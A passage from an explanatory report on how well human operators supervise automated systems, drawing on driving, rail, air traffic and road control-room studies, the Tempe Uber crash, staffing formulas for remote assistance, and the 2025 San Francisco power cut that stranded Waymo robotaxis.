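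Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People watching a machine decide don't have to work out what the information means, as they would if they were making the decision themselves. This differs from fading attention, because a person may watch the display continuously and still not understand it well enough to take over.

### How the causes combine

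The table compares the five causes, using an operator in a traffic management centre as the example.

| Cause | What happens | When it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | The operator stops taking in the screen | Late in a long, quiet watch |
| Rare targets | The operator searches too briefly or takes the fault for normal traffic | When faults hardly ever occur |
| Complacency | The operator spends the time on other work | When the operator is busy and the system has been reliable |
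| Acceptance of wrong advice | The operator follows the system despite contrary evidence | When the system recommends an action or stays silent |
| Loss of awareness | The operator sees the fault but cannot work out what to do | After a long period without making decisions |

One failure can involve several of these. If a gantry shows 70 mph above a queue, a tired operator may not look at the screen, and a busy one may look and move on. Another may notice the number but assume that the software knows something about the queue. The chance of a successful intervention is

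P(catch) = P(look) × P(recognise) × P(realise one must act) × P(act in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 0.9, the operator catches about 66 per cent of failures. Perfect looking alone would raise that only to 73 per cent.

More reliable automation makes most of these causes worse, because faults become rarer, trust grows and people make fewer decisions themselves. It can still be safer overall. Suppose a controller goes from 100 dangerous faults a year to 10, and operators who used to catch 80 per cent of them now catch only 40 per cent. Uncaught faults fall from 20 a year to 6. The danger is in designing the rest of the system as though operators still caught 80 per cent.

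### The Volvo test-track study

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who were watching the road would act when the automation failed to respond. They ran three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each driver supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either a full garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car, leaving the driver about three seconds to react.

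In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver began steering before the automatic braking started.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. They had read or heard that the system had limitations and that they were responsible for intervening. They also received reminders when they looked away for too long, and 30 of them were told to keep their hands on the wheel and reminded if they let go.

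| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, attention reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training, attention reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28%) |

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what they call an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and they realised too late that it would not. One driver recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle.

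Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. Drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed. The rule about holding the wheel did not affect how soon drivers responded.

The headline result, that people crashed with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, does not describe every crash. Of the nine drivers who crashed despite the hands-on-wheel rule, seven were holding the wheel in the last 15 seconds. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, against 7 per cent of those who did not crash. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why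 they hadn't acted.

The crash rate may not hold on real roads either. The track had no other traffic, the model car did not look real, and a backup driver was on board. Some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. The study is better evidence that drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene than of how often this happens.

Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish silent failures from declared limitations, which the car's manual often describes. The obstacle on the track was a declared limitation. In the second experiment, the car also drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, which was much closer to a silent failure. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag, so experiencing the drift evidently did not prepare all of them for a different kind of error.

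Meta-analyses give only indirect evidence of how often people miss failures that come without a warning. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies of process control, supervisory control and aviation to compare degrees of automation, but they did not compare failures with and without a warning. Victor and colleagues summarise the result as showing that more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong. The large meta-analysis of takeover times left out drivers who never reacted, who are the people who matter most when there is no warning.

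### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The table shows the last seconds before the crash, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

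| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
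| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other"; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Off | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber had added the one-second suppression of braking to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and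 slow the car gradually. The failure was therefore silent for most of the sequence, and the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian when the alert came.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The driver was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

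About 19 minutes earlier, the software had announced that it was disengaging, and the same driver had taken control within three seconds. The driver could evidently respond to a warning, but the company was relying on the driver to catch errors that came without one.

NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because of the phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of safety drivers and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The company had made several decisions that left more depending on one person's attention:

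- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.
- About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, after a tablet had made it easier to record events.
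- It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make, usually after somebody had reported a problem, found 18 drivers who had broken the ban on using phones.
- It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

The board called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That explains only part of it, because starting a television programme before a drive is a deliberate breach of the rules, not a lapse of attention. But the driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and a long run of uneventful trips makes such a breach feel safer. Uber's training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, and its rules told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, but Mackworth had found decades earlier that telling people to be attentive was not enough.

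When Uber resumed testing, it put a second employee back in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The second employee could report a colleague who watched television, but the visual search experiments suggest that a second observer may do less to catch rare errors. Companies that put a safety monitor in a robotaxi depend on similar attention, and they need it most when the car has gone a long time without a mistake.

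### Whether cameras and reminders solve the problem

Such a camera might well have saved the pedestrian's life in Tempe, because the driver would have had to look up from the phone much earlier. The Volvo study also shows that reminders raised the share of time drivers had their eyes on the road from 76 to 93 per cent, measured from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle. Glances away of more than eight seconds disappeared in the second experiment.

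28 per cent of the drivers who received reminders still crashed. A camera can measure the direction of a driver's gaze, but not whether the driver expects the car to brake. Classroom training was meant to correct that expectation but did not do so for everybody. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving by the car may have outweighed what the drivers had learned in class.

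Reminders may still be useful. The study had no group that faced the obstacle without reminders and without automatic braking, so nobody knows how many more drivers would have crashed. Gaze can help identify drivers at risk. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70 per cent of those who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the 30 minutes before the obstacle. Drivers who responded slowly to reminders were also more likely to crash. A car that detected these signs could slow down or end the automated drive instead of sounding another chime.

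A 2026 simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, points to the same gap between looking and acting. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at the hazards, but drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed, while those supervising the automation tended to wait and see.

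*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes Tesla users who said the car warned them to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. One said that it "gives you that warning regardless". This kind of steering sensor measures force on the wheel, so the car can warn an attentive driver with a light grip and fail to warn an inattentive one with a heavy hand. These individual accounts don't show how common the problem is, but drivers who get many false warnings have a reason to stop taking them seriously.

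Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. De Winter and colleagues tested a version of the second option with 91 people in a simulator. In some conditions, the person drove and the computer took over only when an eye tracker detected distraction. In this arrangement, the machine does the monitoring and the person keeps making decisions, which Endsley and Kiris found helps preserve awareness.

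That arrangement is hard to copy in a traffic management centre, because no operator can set hundreds of signals by hand while a computer monitors for lapses. An eye tracker could confirm that the operator had looked at the gantry showing 70 mph, but to judge that the number was wrong, the operator would also need to know that there was a queue half a mile past the gantry and that the software had not detected it.

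## What happens when control-room operators supervise automation

Takeover times measured in cars don't apply directly to operators in a traffic management centre. A driver controls one vehicle and sees the road through the windscreen, while an operator follows hundreds of vehicles through cameras, maps and detector readings. Operators can influence those vehicles only with signals and signs, which drivers may ignore. Operators often have more time than drivers because a queue can take many minutes to build, but there may be no single moment when they must react.

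Operators also share the work with colleagues, police, road crews and neighbouring authorities, and a long quiet period can end abruptly. In *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024) worked with operators to map one demanding situation each in air, ship and train control. In all three fields, operators alternated between monitoring overall traffic and concentrating on one developing problem, and had difficulty switching between the two. An operator who concentrates on one problem can miss the next. Lundberg and colleagues cite a training exercise in which an air traffic controller overlooked a development on the runway for this reason.

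The information operators get is often coarse. Swedish train controllers, for example, can see only which section of track a train occupies, and a section may be several kilometres long. Cameras give a clearer view, but only of the places an operator chooses to look at. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, recorded where two trained camera operators looked while searching for crime during live shifts. Both spent most of their time looking at a single monitor and surprisingly little looking at the wall of screens, so they had to predict where crime was likely. A traffic operator who works this way will check the usual trouble spots and may miss a mistake that an AI traffic controller makes somewhere else.

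### Three levels of automation in rail signalling

Rail signalling is one of the closest parallels to road traffic control. A signaller decides which train goes first through a junction, much as a traffic signal controls which stream of cars goes first. A safety system called an interlocking prevents the signaller from setting conflicting routes, so a poor decision usually causes a delay rather than a collision.

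In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. Each worked the same half-hour of timetable three times in a training simulator, with a different level of automation each time. In the manual condition, the signaller set every route. With "auto-routes", the software sent trains along preset paths, and the signaller handled any train that needed a different path. With Automatic Route Setting (ARS), the software read the timetable, chose the routes and resolved conflicts between trains.

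After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signallers had to send trains around it. They rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, while an observer recorded what they did. The simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable. The table gives averages, with times per 15-minute period.

| Measure | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
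|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Time spent sitting back and watching | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |
| Time spent using the trackerball | 389 s | 185 s | 108 s |

Signallers performed better with automation, but about two-thirds of the gain came from auto-routes, which are simple preset paths. The difference between auto-routes and ARS was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. The clearest advantage of ARS was that signallers' scores varied much less when they used it.

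When signallers used ARS, their workload roughly doubled after the closure, while in the manual condition it rose by about a quarter. Balfe and colleagues compare this to "clumsy automation", which removes work when there is little to do and helps less when there is a lot. Signallers with ARS still reported the lowest workload after the closure, because the software kept routing trains in the unaffected area. A road operator who closes one street could get the same benefit if an AI traffic controller can keep running the surrounding junctions.

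With automation, signallers also differed more in how they watched. Some stayed alert and upright while others sat back for long periods. In the manual condition, almost nobody sat back. Balfe and colleagues interpret sitting back as a way to regulate workload while keeping some awareness of the traffic. Most of them sat up and became more active once the platform closed.

Signallers using ARS also made heavy use of "reminders", digital markers that block a signal or a piece of track. These exist mainly for safety, but signallers also use them to stop the software from choosing routes they don't want. They spent about 14 seconds per period placing reminders with ARS, and 3 seconds or less in the other conditions. A traffic operator might similarly lock a junction's timings to stop an AI controller from sending cars towards a blocked street. Operators who control software this way have to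 predict what it will do next.

The experiment was small and short, and it tested an announced disruption rather than a silent failure. The performance score covered the whole half-hour, so it doesn't show how well signallers coped after the closure. The team did not measure situation awareness, because no validated test existed for rail signalling.

### Automation that adds work elsewhere

Automation can increase the workload of people who don't supervise it. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) describe a Dutch simulation in which drivers supervised trains that drove themselves. Each control-room team had two traffic controllers, who set routes and manage incidents, and one network controller, who reschedules and cancels trains. In total, 13 traffic controllers and 6 network controllers took part. The control room's software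 did not detect or resolve conflicts for them.

When some trains ran late, traffic controllers rated their workload at 2.8 out of 7 with ordinary trains and 3.6 with automated ones. Network controllers' ratings rose from 2.2 to 3.3. In a second scenario with larger disruptions, workload ratings did not differ significantly. The participants always did the automated runs last and said that knowing the scenarios made the runs easier, so practice may have hidden part of the increase.

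Dressler and colleagues attribute the extra work to a mismatch between the automated trains and the control room's existing software and procedures. For example, participants pointed out that drivers work to the second while Dutch planners work in minutes. Technical problems interrupted some runs, so the team did not measure how well anyone performed. The ratings still suggest a risk for road authorities. An AI traffic controller on a motorway could create work for the people who manage the city streets that the exit ramps lead to.

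### Watching traffic instead of controlling it

In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested what happens when air traffic controllers lose the authority to act. They simulated "Free Flight", a proposal under which pilots would keep their aircraft apart and controllers would monitor them. Fewer than 20 controllers took part. In some runs, they detected potential conflicts between aircraft and resolved them by giving instructions. In others, they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict.

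In an experiment summarized in *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, controllers who were in charge noticed conflicts an average of 251 seconds in advance, compared with 197 seconds for those who were monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in dense traffic, with an average of 17 aircraft in the sector, but caused no delay with 11 aircraft.

Monitoring did not significantly increase the number of conflicts that controllers missed, which was about 65 per cent in dense traffic and 15 per cent in moderate traffic. It also made no clear difference to workload. Controllers did detect conflicts later when monitoring. This may be because a controller who has to give instructions must keep working out where each aircraft will be in a few minutes, while a monitor can put this off.

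The result may overstate the effect of monitoring, because the controllers had little experience of airspace without fixed routes. They were also watching decisions made by pilots, and people may watch software differently. But the pattern is worrying for road traffic, where operators are most likely to need to intervene when the network is full.

*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, a NASA simulation study by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, tested a different arrangement, in which software monitors traffic and alerts a person when it detects a problem. Eight retired air traffic controllers took part. In one condition, they watched the radar display and both detected and resolved conflicts. In the other, the display hid all the aircraft until the software detected a conflict, then showed the full traffic with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted.

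Controllers who had been watching gave an instruction within 30 seconds of detection in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for those who started with a blank display. The gap was slightly wider in heavier traffic, at 64 per cent compared with 51 per cent. Controllers who detected conflicts themselves sometimes waited so that one instruction would fit into a larger plan, whereas those who had just seen the traffic appear tended to fix the conflict straight away.

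Part of the gap may come from the method. The aircraft labels often overlapped when the display came on, and controllers may have had to move them before they could act. In the other condition, timing started when the controller pressed a key to report a conflict, so anyone who pressed it late would appear to have responded faster. Mercer and colleagues also stress that nobody was proposing to blank the display in real air traffic control. Something similar happens routinely in traffic management centres, however, because operators can't watch every junction. When an alarm sounds, they may open a camera view of a place they haven't looked at all day.

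### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Automated advice can improve an operator's work overall but make some errors more likely. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers software that predicted conflicts. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less work. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers who worked without it.

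The closest evidence for road operators comes from a doctoral thesis, *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018). It reports three experiments on ramp metering, which uses traffic lights on a slip road to limit how many cars join a motorway. In each experiment, software recommended raising, lowering or keeping the rate at which cars could enter, and participants had to decide whether the recommendation was right.

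In the first experiment, the recommendation appeared beside a map, a graph of the traffic on the ramp and a diagram of all the ramps. Participants were supposed to accept it only if it fitted the graph and every panel referred to the same ramp. Both conditions were met in 8 of 32 trials. Three traffic professionals from Grenoble got 97 to 100 per cent of the trials right, as did 3 of the 16 students whose results Morar analysed.

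The other 13 students were good at rejecting recommendations that contradicted the graph. When a recommendation fitted the graph but the panels referred to different ramps, they typically got only one trial in eight right. They had checked the recommendation against the data without checking that the data came from the right place. An operator could make the same mistake if a contractor reconnected two detectors the wrong way round, because an AI controller's decisions would then look sensible beside the traffic counts on the screen.

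In the second experiment, Morar varied the software's reliability, and the final analysis included 19 students. Anyone who copied every recommendation would have scored 81 per cent in the reliable condition and 25 per cent in the unreliable one. The students averaged 94 and 90 per cent respectively. Whether they saw the recommendation before or after giving their own answer made no clear difference.

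Having to select a reason for each decision did not make the students more accurate either. It raised the median decision time from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds, and they did slightly worse when the software was reliable. A control room that makes operators tick a reason before they approve a plan may therefore slow them down without making them more careful.

In the third experiment, 24 people with no traffic experience used two displays. The newer one put the traffic data on the map and brought up the relevant camera automatically. It cut the median decision time from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds, mainly because people gathered information faster. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. With the newer display, though, the median score was 95 per cent when the software was right 80 per cent of the time and 85 per cent when it was right 20 per cent of the time. With the older display,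 scores did not differ significantly between these two conditions. An easier display may lead people to check the software less, although the evidence for this is weak.

Morar concludes that people can judge how reliable software is even when nobody tells them whether their answers are correct, mainly because participants agreed with the software about as often as it was right. But a person who always answers correctly would also agree with the software as often as it is right, without thinking about its reliability. Morar raises this objection and replies that participants were not always correct, but they were correct so often that accuracy alone could explain most of the pattern.

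The results are also hard to compare with earlier research by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who found that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable was often worse than none. Morar's students did well with much less reliable advice, but nobody did the task without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the software helped or hindered them.

These experiments tested whether people can check advice that is already in front of them. Participants handled one event at a time, had all the information on screen and often saw wrong recommendations. They did not have to notice a rare error while doing something else, which is when the vigilance and complacency problems described in the previous section are worst.

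### What road control rooms have contributed

Very few researchers have studied operators in working road control rooms. Morar's group did so in the centre that manages the Grenoble ring road, where it observed and interviewed operators and used eye-tracking glasses to record where they looked. How the operators searched for information depended on their experience, on what was available and on the priorities that national and local authorities had set.

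The Grenoble operators already worked with one automated system, which analysed camera images and alerted them when it detected a pedestrian, a cyclist or a stopped vehicle. It was not fully connected to the centre's other software, so scheduled roadworks could set it off. Operators responded by checking the camera the first time an alert came from a particular place. This saves time when a parked maintenance truck keeps triggering alerts, but it could delay the response if a car breaks down beside the truck an hour later.

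Most other research on road operators took place in simulators. *Human Factors in Advanced Traffic Management Systems (ATMS)*, a US progress report, found that operators confirmed more incidents with automated detection than with manual detection. They did best when the detection system was quick and caught most incidents. They also found incidents faster with preset camera views than when they aimed the cameras themselves. In related experiments at Georgia Tech, operators performed better with a fast system that caught more incidents, even though it raised more false alarms.

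This research shows that automation can help operators find crashes, but not how well operators cope when the automation goes wrong. FHWA acknowledged in the 1990s that the effects of a malfunctioning automatic system on operators were "not clear". No published experiment yet seems to have had professional traffic operators take over from a failing AI traffic controller.

Newer research on AI in control rooms has not filled the gap. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) reports a search of four databases and an in-depth analysis of 25 studies from the past decade. Four of the studies were about power grids, four about nuclear plants and two about railways, but none were about road traffic control. The search required the term "control room" or a variant, so it may have missed studies that refer only to traffic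 management centres.

Only 11 of the 25 studies involved users, and in 8 of those, users helped evaluate the system but not design it. Twenty studies dealt with situation awareness, 12 with trust and 7 with whether operators could understand the system's reasons. Researchers usually measured trust by asking people how much they trusted the system. The Volvo test-track study showed that drivers with high trust can respond poorly, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that operators would catch an error.

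### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Researchers disagree about whether people cope worse with failures when automation does more of the work. The "degree of automation" rises when software does more within a stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as deciding instead of only displaying information. The meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved but performance when the automation failed got worse. The harm was most likely when software went from analysing information to selecting actions. In road traffic, this is roughly the step from showing that speeds are falling to recommending a lane closure.

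Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in realistic nuclear control-room work and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that Jamieson and Skraaning had not properly tested for it.

Both results could be right if the effect depends on who the operators are. Balfe and colleagues point out that most automation research uses artificial tasks, inexperienced participants or both. A student who learned a task that morning may know little about the process beyond what the software shows. Experienced operators know how the process normally behaves, and nuclear operators also have written procedures and colleagues who may notice what they miss. These advantages could make up for some of the awareness lost to automation.

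The type of failure may matter too. An operator who knows the automation has stopped can start working on the problem at once, as the signallers did when the platform closed, whereas one who receives a plausible but wrong recommendation first has to doubt it. Two studies of performance "when automation fails" can therefore measure quite different abilities.

Jamieson and Skraaning may also have missed a real effect. Realistic experiments need professional operators, who are hard to recruit. Balfe and colleagues had to stop at six signallers because the signal box was short of staff. If each of n people works under two conditions, the smallest average difference that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

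d = 2.8 / √n

where d is measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores. With 24 people, d is about 0.57. With six, it is about 1.14, and the approximation is optimistic for such small groups. A study of six people will therefore often miss an effect that matters in practice. The same caution applies to the rail experiment, where the lack of a significant difference between auto-routes and ARS doesn't prove that they perform equally well.

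The rail experiment supports the first half of the trade-off, since performance improved and workload fell as automation increased. It can't settle the second half because it did not measure performance after the closure separately. For now, it would be risky to assume that the trade-off doesn't affect professional operators. Many laboratory experiments support it, and road operators may lack the procedures and crews that could protect people in a nuclear plant.

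### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's prediction that operators lose skills they no longer use is hard to test, because the loss could take months or years and most experiments last less than a day. Some of the best evidence comes from pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and fly by hand was largely intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which navigation step came next.

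If this applies to control rooms, operators will probably remember how to switch a junction to manual but find it harder to work out which junction to change and how that will affect queues at neighbouring junctions. CANSO's *Monitoring* (2022), an article from an air traffic industry body, describes similar expertise among air traffic controllers. They build a picture of the traffic from fairly raw data and use established techniques to keep aircraft apart, and a monitoring role would give them less practice at both.

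In the rail experiment, signallers got much less practice at setting routes when they used ARS. They spent an average of 16 seconds per 15-minute period on it, compared with 127 seconds in the manual condition. These times do not measure skill loss, and signallers who regularly deal with disruptions may get enough practice to stay competent. In the Dutch simulation, participants named skill loss as a risk for train drivers, but the team did not test for it.

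Swedish train controllers have kept more of their practice, partly because they usually leave some of their automation off. Their software can set several switches in a row automatically, but controllers find that this interferes with how far ahead they plan, or that the settings no longer suit the traffic when the time comes.

Some road operators have no manual skill to lose. When Morar's project began, the ramp meters in Grenoble followed preset schedules, and operators could only switch them on or off. Morar recruited people with no traffic experience for the third experiment partly because professional operators would also have needed training. If a learned controller ran the meters and failed, the operators could switch them off or return to the preset schedules, but they would have no experience of choosing metering rates themselves.

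## When many handovers arrive at once

Most experiments have given operators one disruption or one recommendation at a time. On a real network, a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can leave hundreds of machines needing a person within the same few minutes. An organisation with enough staff for an ordinary day may then have far too few, even if everyone on duty works quickly and makes no mistakes. In one well-documented case, in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco while waiting for people to answer their requests.

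### How many machines one person can serve

Suppose a robot can run for 20 minutes before it needs help, and a person takes 2 minutes to help it. During those 20 minutes the person can help ten other robots, so one person can look after 11. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore it to acceptable performance, including time spent thinking.

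The rule assumes that the machines are alike and independent, that the person notices each request immediately, and that requests come far enough apart for the person to handle them one at a time. Olsen and Goodrich themselves point out that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way, and that people can keep only so many robots' situations in mind.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time WT that a machine spends waiting because the person is busy or hasn't noticed the problem:

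fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the robots in the example wait 3 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 11 to 5. In a simulation where one person supervised four military drones, including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

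Researchers disagree about whether the original rule is too generous. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that its two most common versions overestimate how many robots a person can handle, partly because people misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematical analysis and simulation and found that the largest workable team was always at least as big as the fan-out. The order in which the person served the robots also mattered. The findings could differ because a simulated person may never overlook a robot.

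### Why average demand misleads

Call centres often use the Erlang C formula to decide how many people they need. If N people are on duty, and A is the number that average demand would keep busy, the chance that a new request has to wait is

P(wait) = X / (S + X)

where X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A), and S is the sum of Aᵏ / k! for k from 0 to N − 1.

An invented company has 800 robotaxis and ten helpers, who can each clear two requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send 14 requests a minute, so A is 7 and the helpers are busy 70 per cent of the time. The formula gives a 22 per cent chance of waiting and an average wait of about two seconds, so the company looks well staffed.

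That result depends on requests being independent, so that busy minutes occur by chance and soon pass. In an emergency, many cars may need help at once. Goodall (2024) examines this case in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. If every car in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once per 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency left them all needing a remote driver at once, there would be nearly eight cars for every operator in the country. Even if every operator were on duty and served only Boston, helping all the cars would take almost 40 minutes.

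The rate of 397 hours comes from Waymo's 2018 tests in California, so the totals are out of date. The mismatch would remain with a better rate, because a company whose cars need help less often also hires fewer helpers.

Requests that arrive in batches can cause long waits even when staff are idle most of the time, according to *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019). Suppose the ten helpers receive nothing for an hour and then 200 requests at once. They are busy for only a sixth of the time, yet they take ten minutes to answer everyone. The company would need 100 helpers to answer everyone within one minute, and they would be idle for more than 98 per cent of the hour. The paper shows mathematically that spare staff must grow in proportion to the size of the batch.

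### How a backlog grows and levels off

Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic signals, and each of the 800 cars needs a person's confirmation every ten minutes instead of about once an hour. The cars send 80 requests a minute and the helpers clear 20, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the helpers will need another 600 / 20 = 30 minutes to clear the last of them.

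A car that has stopped to wait sends no new requests, however, so the backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop. If B cars are waiting, the other 800 − B send (800 − B) / 10 requests a minute. The backlog levels off when the helpers can keep up with them:

(800 − B) / 10 = 20, so B = 600

With this correction, about 380 cars are waiting after ten minutes and 570 after half an hour. Three-quarters of the fleet ends up standing still, and each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for 30.

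The fan-out rule gives the same result. When the neglect time drops from 57 minutes to 10 and each request takes half a minute, one helper can serve 21 cars instead of about 115. Ten helpers can then serve 210 cars, down from more than 1,100 that morning.

Doubling the number of helpers from ten to 20 would still leave 400 cars waiting, and it would take at least 40 helpers to prevent a lasting backlog. If the cars went back to needing a confirmation once an hour, the original ten helpers could clear the backlog, but it would take them nearly an hour. If the company suspended its service and every car parked as soon as it got an answer, clearing the backlog would take 30 minutes.

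### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for the answer. The assistant gives advice but does not drive the car.

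On a normal day, cars wait only briefly for an answer. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that answers take seconds on average, and that cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant replies. The company staffs for expected demand, tracking requests by city, time of day and projected mileage to work out how many assistants it needs. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43.

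The table combines Waymo's and the city's accounts of the day. Waymo's account comes from its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services (Waymo, 2026). *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account, which draws on emergency call and dispatch records.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
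| From 12:00 | Signals begin to go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| 2:18 | Firefighters set out for the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car to make room for other units | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual level and answers slow down | Waymo |
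| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocks one of their units, and a dispatcher is still on hold with the company at 5:53 | SFMTA |
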